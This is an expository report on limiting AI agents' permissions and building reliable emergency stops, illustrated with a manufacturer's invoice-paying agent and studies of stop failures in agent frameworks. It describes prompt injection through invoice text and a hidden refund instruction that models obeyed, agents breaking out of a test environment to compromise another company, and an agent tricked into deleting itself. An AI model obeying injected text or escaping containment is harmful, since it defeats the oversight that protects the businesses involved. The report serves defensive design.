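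The manufacturer's payment grants already follow this principle, because none of their terms come from the invoice. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, a system that also checks where the sensitive values in a tool call came from.

Free text is harder because once the model has combined an invoice, an order and an earlier email into one paragraph, the harness can't easily tell which source contributed which words. It can treat the whole paragraph as untrusted, which is safe but will block many legitimate replies, or it can trust the model's account of its sources, which an injected sentence may have influenced.

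### Harmless permissions that combine

The price list leaked because the same agent could read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out. Each permission is reasonable for an invoice agent, and a reviewer who checked the role's permissions one at a time would probably approve them all. Separation of duty wouldn't help unless somebody had already listed the combination as forbidden.

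A guideline called the Agents Rule of Two does forbid it. Parkinson and colleagues build the rule into their proposal for "elastic" least privilege, in which an agent starts with little authority and borrows more for limited periods. Borrowing uses up a budget, and the price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here s is the multiplier on the price, and φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session already has. If the session has one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. If it has two, φ is 2/3 and s is 3. The system always refuses the third, whatever the price. A session keeps a property even after the permission behind it expires, because what the agent read is still in its context.

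Applied strictly, the rule would stop the invoice agent from doing its job, which involves reading strangers' invoices, using suppliers' bank details and sending email. One way to avoid this is to split the work between two runs. The first reads the invoice, with no access to company records, and outputs only a supplier number, an order number and an amount. The second checks those against the records and schedules the payment without receiving the invoice's text. A sentence hidden in the invoice can still make the first run output a wrong number, but it can't reach the second run, which has access to the price list.

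This works well for the bearings invoice but badly for an invoice with a long explanation of why half the order is late. No one has shown how the elastic scheme performs in practice. Parkinson and colleagues present it as a research agenda, and one of their open questions is whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices.

### Limits per agent and limits per task

Wei and Xiong give a simple example in which two agents, each allowed one purchase, make two between them. Neither exceeds its limit, and this can happen without any timing error. The organisation meant the limit to cover the whole job, but it applies to each agent separately.

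The manufacturer could make this mistake with its task grants. Suppose the bearings supplier sends an invoice for €8,240 and, a week later, sends it again under a new number. Each invoice starts its own run, and each run receives a grant for one payment of up to €8,240 against the same order. The accounting system adds up payments per invoice, so it treats the two invoices as separate and pays €16,480 in total. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to the whole order, and payments from every run have to count against it.

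Retries cause a similar problem. If the connection drops after the accounting system accepts a payment but before the harness receives the confirmation, the agent can't determine whether the payment went through and may reasonably try again. The harness should attach the same reference number to both attempts so that the accounting system can recognise the second as a repeat.

### Maker and checker on the same model

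Banks call the person who enters a transaction the maker and the person who releases it the checker. A company could give both jobs to agents, with separate accounts and mutually exclusive roles. This would satisfy the static constraint on roles, since neither account could complete a payment alone. But if both agents run on the same model, the checker's decision may be little more than a repeat of the maker's.

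The value of a checker depends on how often it misses what the maker has already missed:

P(both miss) = P(maker misses) × P(checker misses, given that the maker missed)

Suppose the maker agent and the checker agent each miss 10 of every 100 forged invoices. If their errors were independent, only one forgery would get past both. If the checker also misses seven of the maker's ten, the company has paid for a second agent that catches only three. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for payment agents. It is likely to be high, because a misleading layout or hidden instruction that works on a model once will probably work on it again.

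Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to find such pairs at the design stage. He draws agents as points in a graph. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or the two can exchange messages, and the potential influence exceeds a threshold that the security team sets. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows, so a maker that writes a note for its checker may gain some of the checker's power to release payments. The theory covers only exposure and can't show that a note would sway the checker. Parisel has not tested it on working agents.

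The pair is more useful when the checker works from different evidence than the maker. The checker could receive the purchase order and the goods-received record, without the invoice's free text or the maker's explanation, and independently work out what the company owes. Using a different model might also help, though two models can miss the same errors. For many invoices, a fixed rule that compares three numbers would be a better checker than either model, because persuasive text can't change its result.

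### Granting effects instead of calls

To address most of these problems, Wei and Xiong propose defining authority by its effects. A grant would list what an agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change and how much it may spend on one task. For example, the permission "send email" would become "ask this supplier about this order". A renewal would fall outside the grant even though the agent could afford it, because the list doesn't include signing a new contract.

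Someone has to keep the description of each tool's effects up to date. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action, and advises companies to block new actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. A company with a dozen tools can manage this, but one with several hundred may struggle.

The system that carries out an action also has to check who is calling, and many tool servers don't. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 7,973 live servers, the figure that Wei and Xiong cite. They found 28,715 candidates using two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each an opening message and kept those that gave a valid reply.

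The share of servers without authentication, about 41%, may be less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's customer-records system, which was meant to be internal but let any visitor query more than 5,000 records. All 119 tested OAuth servers had flaws, but this may not hold for OAuth servers in general, because the 119 weren't a random sample. They came from a group of 2,428, after the researchers had removed those they couldn't register with automatically or test from end to end.

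*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, although some of those used fixed keys instead. A more worrying finding was that 687 tools, across a larger group of 640 servers, ran operating-system commands for anyone who could connect. On a server like that, a carefully written task grant does not limit what a stranger can do.

### What tighter limits cost

Narrow grants also block some legitimate work. A haulier that really has changed its bank account must wait, as must a supplier that forgot to quote an order number. If 30 of the manufacturer's 400 daily invoices need a person to issue a second grant, and each takes four minutes, the accounts department spends two hours a day on them. The manufacturer may still benefit overall, but it chose an agent over conventional software to handle those awkward invoices.

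People also find ways around controls that get in their way. OpenAI warns that friction can push users towards tools with less oversight, and advises letting operators see which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. People who face many approval requests tend to approve nearly all of them, which weakens the alternative of asking a person each time.

The benchmarks ran in simulation, so it is largely unknown how the benefits compare with these drawbacks in a working company. Zhou and Zhang argue that future tests should count the unauthorised effects an agent could still have produced as well as those it did produce. This matters for rare events, because an agent could handle 10,000 test invoices perfectly while holding a permission that would let it email the whole supplier register to a stranger.

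### Whether rules or judgement should carry the weight

Wei and Xiong conclude that authorisation, not alignment, must control an agent. Alignment means training a model to act as its developers and users intend, and they argue that even a well-trained model sometimes makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer narrow tools, which reduced its over-privileged choices from 64.9% of scenarios to 27%. That error rate is still too high for training to be the only safeguard on a bank account.

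People can't write down everything they want in advance, which is a problem for this view. Zhou and Zhang draw on earlier work in software engineering which found that a system's intended behaviour is often incomplete and hard to state before anyone has used it. In the renewal email example, an effect-based grant forbids new contracts, but something still has to recognise that "yes, please renew" creates one. A fixed rule that searches for the word "renew" would miss "happy to continue as before".

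OpenAI accepts that instructions can improve an agent's judgement and that a second model can flag doubtful cases, but it says neither should be the only protection against an effect that must never happen automatically. This seems right, because tight permissions limit how much a company can lose when an agent misjudges an invoice, while under loose permissions the loss could include anything the agent's credentials can reach.

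For the manufacturer, this could mean letting the agent send four standard queries on its own, such as a request for a missing order number, using the address in the supplier register. Anything else it writes would wait as a draft for the accounts payable manager, so the renewal couldn't go out unseen. The agent's judgement would still matter, because the manager may have 40 drafts to read and may well send the renewal without noticing what it does, unless the agent adds a note such as "this would commit us to another year".

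## What stopping an agent involves

Narrow permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but some wrong payments will satisfy every rule, and then somebody has to stop the agent while it is working. An emergency stop halts the agent's effects at once, which matters much more than whether its software is still running. For the invoice agent, this means its work causes no further payments, emails or changes to records.

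### Stopping and similar operations

Several other operations also interrupt an agent, and a product could have a button marked "stop" that performs any of them.

| Operation | What it does to the invoice agent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The harness takes no new steps but keeps the run's state and credentials | Queued payments leave at 16:00 |
| Throttling | The harness limits the agent to, say, ten payments an hour | Wrong payments continue, only more slowly |
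| Cancelling a task | The harness asks one run to end | The run may finish first, and other runs continue |
| Ending the process | The operating system closes the harness | Credentials still work, and so do queues elsewhere |
| Revoking a credential | The authorisation server withdraws it | Work that other systems have accepted continues |
| Disabling one tool | The harness refuses payment requests | The agent can still send emails |
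| Rolling back | The accounting system reverses earlier entries | The agent can make new ones |

Cancelling a task is often only a request to stop it. Both MCP and A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, define cancellation this way (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*). An acknowledgement means that the other system accepted the request or tried to act on it, but the task may still finish.

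Stopping an agent prevents new effects but doesn't roll back those that have already happened. Zhu and Wang treat rollback as separate work that needs its own authorisation. This is sensible because an agent that has just paid the wrong people, for example, shouldn't be in charge of correcting the payments.

### Why credentials and accepted work outlast the process

Suppose the IT engineer ends the harness's process at 10:13, a minute after the authorisation server issued a five-minute credential for the bearings payment. The accounting system checks the credential's signature and expiry time, but not whether the program that requested it is still running. If the harness had already passed a copy to another service, that service could use it until 10:17.

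The engineer may not even have ended the run for good, because the background program that starts runs could treat the stop as a crash and restart the run.

Revoking the credential helps only if the revocation reaches the accounting system. A system that verifies signatures by itself may never check with the server whether a credential is still valid, which is a good reason to keep credential lifetimes short. Revocation also doesn't stop a request that the accounting system has already accepted, because the system sends queued payments to the bank without checking the agent's credential again.

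### What machine safety requires of a stop

Engineers worked out much of this for factory machinery before AI agents existed. *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires an emergency stop that a person can start with a single action. The stop must always be available and must override the machine's other functions without impairing protective ones, such as releasing a trapped person. An agent's stop should likewise leave the transaction log and the accounting system's payment checks running.

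People must be able to press the button without thinking through the consequences. The manufacturer therefore has to work out beforehand what happens to its suppliers if payments stop for a day, rather than leave that to a clerk who sees something wrong.

ISO also forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards, and excludes machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk. A stop is similarly ineffective against some of an agent's actions. For instance, it can prevent the next email but can't recall the one that caused the alarm. For actions like this, a delay or an approval beforehand is more useful than a better emergency stop.

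Another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric summarises. Category 0 cuts power to the machine's moving parts immediately. Category 1 brings them to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings them to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. According to *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, only categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger.

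Revoking an agent's credentials is the closest equivalent to cutting a machine's power. In a category 0 stop, the engineer would end every run and revoke every credential immediately, even halfway through a payment. In category 1, the harness would accept no new invoices and give each run perhaps 30 seconds to finish or undo its current step, and then the engineer would revoke the credentials. Category 2 would pause the agent but leave its credentials active. This suits maintenance but not an emergency, because a stray command could restart the agent with all its authority.

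Cutting the power stops a robot arm, but a payment that an agent has already queued can still go through after the agent is stopped. To have the same effect as cutting the power, a stop must also block payments in the accounting system and outgoing messages in the mail system.

The standard's rules on how much one button should stop are easier to apply to agents. ISO's default is for each button to stop the whole machine, but a button may stop a smaller section where a full stop would create hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. For agents, OpenAI instead advises revoking the narrowest affected authority to preserve useful work. That works when the responders know what has gone wrong. In the first few minutes they often don't, so the manufacturer would do better to hold all payments and release the good ones as it identifies them.

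### A safe state when half a transaction is done

A safe state is a condition in which a halted system causes no further harm. Switching everything off doesn't always produce one. Perez describes how a chemical plant's running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff and automatic equipment have to shut the plant down in a set order.

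A stop can also leave a payment half finished. The invoice agent makes two entries for each invoice, one to record it and one to schedule the payment. If the agent is stopped between them, the accounts contain an invoice with no scheduled payment. After a restart, the agent may record the invoice again, or the duplicate check may reject it and leave the supplier unpaid. If the agent schedules the payment first, a stop could leave the invoice looking unpaid, and somebody could pay it a second time.

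The simplest remedy is for the accounting system to make both entries in one indivisible step, so a stop can't leave one without the other. This works inside a single system but can't include an email or a transfer that has reached the bank. For those, the safe state is that the money doesn't move and a person can see what is unresolved. The engineer can look up a payment request by its reference number to see whether the accounting system accepted it. If the outcome is still unknown, the request should go to a person rather than back to the agent to retry.

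The state an agent is stopped in may be safe at first but not for long. Holding a haulier's payment overnight harms nobody, but after two weeks without payment the haulier may stop delivering.

### Where an agent's authority can survive

Zhu and Wang use "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority after the program that started the work has ended. The invoice agent could leave several carriers behind.

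| Carrier | Example | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | A payment waiting for 16:00 | Hold it in the accounting system |
| Scheduled job | A second attempt at a failed payment, due at 15:00 | Delete the job and disable whatever creates such jobs |
| Delegated credential | A payment credential that another service holds | Revoke it and confirm that the accounting system refuses it |
| Reservation | €8,240 set aside under the daily cap | Block its conversion into a payment, then release the amount |
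| Sub-agent | A sub-agent checking a late delivery | Stop it, along with any work it has passed on |
| Webhook (an automatic message between systems) | A goods-received notice that starts a new run | Disable the notice or refuse the runs it starts |

An engineer who checks only the machine the agent runs on may find none of these. Someone has to list them before an emergency and update the list whenever the agent gets a new tool.

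### An effect after every sign of success

Zhu and Wang construct a hypothetical case in which a stop fails even though three accurate signals suggest that it worked. A remote program does work for two parties, A and B. A's work places a message in a durable queue (one that survives a crash) and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The person in charge of A's work then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the token that started it, and sees that the local process has ended. But the queue had already accepted the message, so the remote program picks it up and turns the reservation into a completed transaction.

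If the remote program were left running, A's old work would continue through it, and the program would still have valid authority from B. Shutting it down would prevent this but would also stop B's legitimate work. At the manufacturer, the shared program could be a service that retries failed payments for both the invoice agent and the payroll department. Switching it off might leave employees unpaid.

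### Proving that the stop is complete

Zhu and Wang's proposed remedy first retires the grant under which the agent worked. The system that issues authority keeps a version number for each source of authority, and the stop permanently raises that number, say from 7 to 8. The system then rejects any request to create, pass on or enlarge authority under version 7. In the same step, it freezes a list of the systems that the agent's work could reach and the messages already sent between them. Work that already has version 7 authority can still succeed at this point.

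The next task is to find that work without stopping anyone else's. Each job needs a record of which sets of authority would be sufficient for it and which set it is using. If the sufficient sets are {A} and {B}, either party's authority is enough. The job can then continue after A's authority is gone, but only if the system checks B's current authority and formally switches the job to it. If the only sufficient set is {A, B}, the job needs both parties' authority and must end when A's is gone.

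Each system that can still accept an effect then installs a barrier, after which it refuses anything under version 7. For the invoice agent, these would include the accounting system and the mail server. A request may arrive while the stop is still spreading, so each system uses the order of entries in its own records to decide which came first. For every effect k that system p accepted under the retired grant, the rule is

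k <ₚ bₚ

where bₚ is the barrier and <ₚ means "earlier in p's own records". Every such effect also needs a receipt, so that an investigator can see exactly what got through. There is no need to compare the clocks of different systems.

Barriers still leave the messages in between. One system can truthfully report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another an empty inbox just before it receives it. Each message therefore needs a unique identifier and exactly one final outcome: a listed system accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired. The accounts balance when

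messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages with a final outcome

The comparison uses identifiers because a simple count could balance by accident, for instance if one message went missing and another appeared twice.

The verdict is "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell". "Stopped" requires a barrier at every listed system and a final outcome for every message and every piece of affected work. If any job is known to be live, the verdict is "not stopped", even if other evidence is missing. If no job is known to be live but some evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "cannot tell", and waiting alone doesn't change it to "stopped". "Stopped" means only that the old grant can't cause new effects at the listed systems, and earlier effects may not have been reversed.

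Zhu and Wang prove that a "stopped" verdict is never false if their assumptions hold, including a complete list of systems and a barrier that no effect can bypass. They also prove that some systems make a reliable verdict impossible. For example, if a supplier's website provides neither a full list of pending work nor a way to block it, an order that will still go through may look identical to one that won't. The correct verdict is then "cannot tell", and a company that wants a definite one has to choose a different service.

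### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and ran 17 test cases, all of which gave the expected result. The most informative cases used the same late effect, which a separate worker process had scheduled before anyone tried to stop it. The effect went through in both cases with cancellation alone, and in the one case where the system retired the grant but installed no barrier. It failed in both cases that also had a barrier. The barrier remained in place after a restart, and it blocked a process that had loaded its data before the stop.

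A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected 44 altered records whose digital fingerprints the researchers had recalculated to match, so it was checking the sequence of events as well as the fingerprints.

These tests show fairly clearly that the barrier blocks the late effect and cancellation doesn't. But they involved no real bank, payment or outside service, and each "effect" was an inert record on the researchers' own system. It is still unknown how many commercial accounting systems could install such a barrier or issue the receipts. The manufacturer can at least test the main idea by scheduling a one-cent payment, stopping the agent and checking whether the payment still goes out.

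### Stopping the invoice agent

On Monday night, a faulty import attaches 60 bank accounts to the wrong suppliers in the supplier register. The import doesn't update the date of each account's last change, so the rule that holds payments to recently changed accounts has no effect. On Tuesday the agent schedules payments, and at 16:00 the accounting system sends 22 of them to the wrong companies. At 14:30 on Wednesday, with 260 payments in the queue, a supplier rings to ask why it has received €6,300 it wasn't owed.

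1. The clerk who took the call puts a hold on the whole payment queue. The accounting system will send nothing at 16:00 and refuses new payment requests from the agent.
2. The treasurer asks the bank to seek the return of Tuesday's 22 payments, starting with the one the supplier reported.
3. The IT engineer retires the agent's standing delegation and revokes its credentials, and the mail system blocks its outgoing messages.
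4. The engineer prevents new runs from starting, ends the current ones and closes the remaining carriers. Invoices continue to collect in the inbox.
5. The engineer matches every payment request that the harness sent with an acceptance or refusal in the accounting system.
6. The accounts payable manager compares the queue with a copy of the supplier register from before the import, cancels the wrong payments and releases the right ones.

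Shutting down the agent first would still leave 260 payments on their way to the bank. If the supplier had rung at 15:58, the manufacturer might have had time only for the hold. The hold also covers payments that employees scheduled using the same faulty register.

| Payment on Wednesday at 14:30 | Can the manufacturer still stop it? |
|---|---|
| The model has requested it, but the harness hasn't sent it | Yes, by ending the run |
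| The harness has sent it, but the accounting system hasn't accepted it | Yes, the hold makes the accounting system refuse it |
| It is in Wednesday's queue | Yes, and the hold removes the 16:00 deadline |
| The accounting system sent it to the bank on Tuesday | No, the manufacturer can only ask for the money back |

### Who may stop the agent, and on what evidence

Stopping an agent takes more than a working hold button. Perez argues that any system for stopping a dangerous activity has to specify what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. This is easy for an escalator, because the danger is visible and anyone present may press the button. With an agent, the developer, the company using it and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of it, and each knows only some of what is happening.

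In process plants, the person who notices a danger often lacks the authority to shut anything down. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The manufacturer can give more people the authority to stop payments, since holding a payment for an hour is much safer than halting a refinery. Anyone in accounts or treasury should be able to impose the hold, but only the accounts payable manager and the treasurer may lift it.

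People also need to know that they are allowed to act. In February 2026, a man was trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes while riders passed without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When a second person was trapped on the same escalator in July, somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but they support OpenAI's advice to practise the response before giving an agent broad autonomy.

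Open access to the hold shouldn't extend to strangers. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because someone had changed their display name to match the owner's. The hold should therefore require a company login and act directly on the accounting system, not through a message to the agent.

A hold can be placed on modest evidence, because a mistaken one does little harm. One supplier's report of an unexpected payment should be enough. The manufacturer could also set automatic triggers, such as three suppliers sharing one bank account or a day's total reaching twice the usual amount. These are useful when an agent drifts from its task in small steps, none of which looks alarming by itself. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught most violations three or four steps before they occurred.

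OpenAI would limit automatic responses to well-defined containment steps that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. Under that rule, a monitoring program could hold the payment queue and alert the treasurer, but couldn't cancel or release payments.

Diagnosing the fault takes knowledge from several people. The supplier knows that the payment was wrong, the supplier-data clerk can recognise the faulty accounts, and the engineer can find the import. The agent's own explanation may help, but it shouldn't settle the diagnosis. Perez warns that an AI system can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it.

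### Conditions for restarting

In machine safety, resetting an emergency stop and restarting the machine are separate steps. ISO (1996) already made this distinction, and the current edition requires a deliberate reset that doesn't itself start the machine. Operators also have to inspect the machine first. Likewise, lifting the hold on the invoice agent should not restore its credentials or start its runs.

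OpenAI advises companies to write down the conditions each agent must meet before it can resume. The manufacturer's list could require a corrected supplier register, a known outcome for every payment request and a "stopped" verdict for the old delegation. The finance director would then issue a new delegation, since reactivating the old one could restart a forgotten job. Somebody also has to deal with the backlog, which would reach about 800 invoices after a two-day stop. An agent that processes them all at once could repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

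A staged restart limits that risk. Perez cites Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company withdrew in June 2026 after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards, and restored access in stages until July 1. The manufacturer could restart its agent with 20 invoices from suppliers whose accounts the clerk has confirmed by phone, and have the accounts payable manager release each payment. If all 20 payments reach the right accounts, the agent could handle 100 invoices the next day.

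## Why emergency stops fail in practice

The manufacturer's hold on payments works because the accounting system enforces it. Many companies rely instead on the stop functions in an agent framework, which is a library of ready-made parts for building a harness. These functions pause a run for approval, cancel it, or end it after a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested them in six open-source frameworks and found that none met all of a user's reasonable expectations.

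### Four guarantees and six frameworks

Khan reduces those expectations to four guarantees:

1. Approval: while a person is deciding, none of the run's controlled actions takes effect.
2. Rejection: a rejected action never takes effect.
3. Resumption: when a paused run continues, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Cancellation: once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing further from that run takes effect.

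An action "takes effect" at its commit point. The frameworks' makers don't formally promise these guarantees. Khan infers them from function names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole run stops. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch with expectations and leaves it to the makers to say which are bugs.

The main tests used no language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Khan wrote small programs in which each action only added a line to a log, then checked whether the line appeared before or after the approval, cancellation or timeout. Khan decided what would count as a failure before running each test, and got the same results in at least three computing environments.

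| Framework | Can an action take effect while approval is pending? | Can it happen twice after resumption? | Can it happen after cancellation? | Can it happen despite a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
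| CrewAI | Has no approval beforehand | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the timeout report comes late |

The approval failure happens because frameworks often run several branches of work at once, and pausing one branch doesn't stop the others. Suppose the invoice agent asks the accounts payable manager to approve a payment of €14,300 and, in the same step, emails the supplier that the money is on its way. The email can go out while the manager is still reading the invoice. Rejecting the payment would then be too late to stop the email, so the first and second guarantees both fail.

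Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out when this happens. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the pause took effect before the decision. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. This suggests that engineers can guard against the problem by placing every action that needs approval after the approval, on the same path.

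LangGraph restarts a paused step from the beginning, so it can repeat a payment made earlier in that step. Whether cancellation works depends on how the tool runs. Three frameworks cleanly cancelled tools that they could interrupt, but a tool running on a separate thread carried on after the framework had reported it cancelled. An engineer who tests cancellation on the invoice agent's email tool may therefore not find out whether its payment tool would stop.

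### How often live models trigger the failure

A framework's weakness matters only if models make requests that expose it. Khan ran four models on LangGraph, using three tasks known to trigger the approval failure. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while a DeepSeek model had none.

Whenever a model requested the consequential action together with another tool in one turn, the action ran before it was approved. This happened every time because Khan's workflow put the approval on one branch and the action on a neighbouring one, an arrangement that always fails in LangGraph. The frequency of the failure therefore depends on how often models make such combined requests. Across a wider set of ten tasks, GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it requested the consequential action,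 the highest overall rate of any model tested. Khan wrote those tasks to make combined requests possible, so they don't show how common the problem is in ordinary work.

The results on ordinary benchmark tasks were more reassuring. Khan examined 431 turns from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs for a shop and an airline. In 71 of those turns, a model requested at least one consequential action, but never together with a harmless look-up. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. GPT-4o requested several consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any, but Claude never did.

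That habit may not hold for every job. Khan also gave GPT-4o five operations, each with two independent steps, such as merging new code and announcing it, and the model requested both steps at once in all 500 runs. An instruction to pay a supplier and tell them has the same structure. An attacker can also encourage this pattern. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's message, GPT-4o made the dangerous combination of requests in 95 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. LangGraph let the refund through during the pause every time.

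Khan found 13 public bug reports that directly describe failures of this general kind, including a cancelled LlamaIndex job that ran to completion. None describes an action taking effect while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. Such failures may be rare, or users may not notice them.

### An external gate and its condition

Khan's proposed fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release every consequential action before a tool performs it. The tool submits the action with the run number and a fixed reference for the action. The gate blocks the action if someone has cancelled the run, if the gate has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected it. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it. Otherwise, the gate releases it.

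With this gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. Khan also ran 20 τ-bench jobs with every action approved immediately. The gate released all 20 actions that changed records, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds, which a payment department wouldn't notice.

Like the enforcement points described earlier, the gate works only if every action passes through it, and a tool that an engineer forgets to connect will bypass it. Khan addresses this by blocking the tools' network access to everything except the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly the first time someone uses it. Actions that work through shared files need a further restriction. The gate also can't recall an action it has released, and if it breaks down, all the actions it controls have to wait.

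A single independent researcher ran the tests and also built the proposed repair. The tests cover particular releases of open-source frameworks, whose makers may since have fixed some of the faults, and leave out agent platforms that run only on a vendor's servers, but they are simple enough for a buyer to repeat. The manufacturer's accounting system already acts as a gate for payments because it holds any above €10,000, whatever the framework does. The agent's emails have no such protection unless the mail system also holds them.

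### What happened in 1,213 reported incidents

Software tests can't show whether anyone stops AI systems when they cause harm, so Perez turned to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules fixed in advance. Removing cases where AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

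In 972 of the incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. This doesn't mean that 80% of stop buttons failed, because Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm. Withdrawing a product afterwards doesn't qualify. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping centre ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The centre took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as having no stop.

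Institutions (companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers) accounted for 209 of the 241 stops, and technical cut-offs inside the system accounted for the other 32.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but didn't exist, because nobody had the legal authority to impose it (506 cases) or nobody had built the technology (126). What was missing varied sharply with the kind of system.

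| Kind of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Where a stop was possible but didn't exist: share lacking legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 58% |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 14% |

The type of harm made a similar difference. Legal authority was the missing element in 92% of cases of economic harm but only 20% of cases of physical harm.

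Perez's "agentic" category, in the bottom row of the table, includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, so the row is not a finding about office software. The 14% is based on 35 incidents. The technology for a stop was missing in 30 of them, and only six of those 30 involved software agents. Agentic systems were stopped more often than others, but Perez can't tell whether this is because people were more cautious about them or because they were more dangerous.

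The data have other weaknesses. A stop that prevents harm rarely becomes news, so the database probably understates how often stops succeed. The two models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed five. He also classified deepfakes and similar content as cases where legal authority was lacking, although no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. A different choice would have moved many cases from the legal column to the technical one.

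The manufacturer has the authority and the technical means to stop its invoice agent. If its stop fails, it will probably be because nobody used it, as happened in the 340 cases where a stop was available.

### Why people leave a stop unused

Even trained people with clear instructions often fail to stop. When a plane's approach to the runway is unstable, airline procedures require the pilot to abandon the landing and go around. A 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites found that pilots do so in only about 3% of such approaches. Presumably most of the approaches they continue end in a normal landing, which teaches them that continuing is fine. A treasurer who has seen ten false alarms about payments may learn the same lesson. Aviation has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore. The manufacturer can write down which events require a hold, so that the treasurer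 doesn't have to argue the case from scratch at 15:50.

Sometimes people don't know that they can stop the system. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing. Similarly, if a company mentions its payment hold only in a security manual, a new clerk may spend the last half-hour before payments go to the bank looking for someone to ask how to stop them.

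An alarm can also reach the wrong organisation, or reach the right one too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI was best able to halt the agents themselves, but according to Perez it did not trace the intrusion to them until four days later. In the manufacturer's case, suppliers are likely to notice a wrong payment first, so their calls have to reach someone who can act on them.

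Some faults in an emergency stop appear only when somebody uses it. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown. An emergency stop that nobody has tried since installation could be broken for years without anyone knowing.

In a rehearsal, a clerk who has never used the hold could try, without help, to stop the one-cent payment suggested earlier. If that takes 25 minutes, an alarm after 15:35 will probably come too late to stop the day's payments. The rehearsal should also cover what happens when the treasurer is on holiday.

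### Wrongful stops and the cost of halting

An emergency stop can itself cause harm. Stopping an escalator suddenly can throw riders off their feet, and London fines people who use emergency systems without good reason. A mistaken hold on payments can leave a small supplier unable to pay its own staff.

Sometimes an emergency stop removes a safeguard. In July 2013, a crew parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec with too few hand brakes applied. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. But the running locomotive had been keeping up the pressure in the air brakes. As the pressure fell, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Stopping the invoice agent could also remove a safeguard. If its server also checks for duplicates among the invoices that employees enter by hand,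 switching the server off would remove that check just when employees take over the work.

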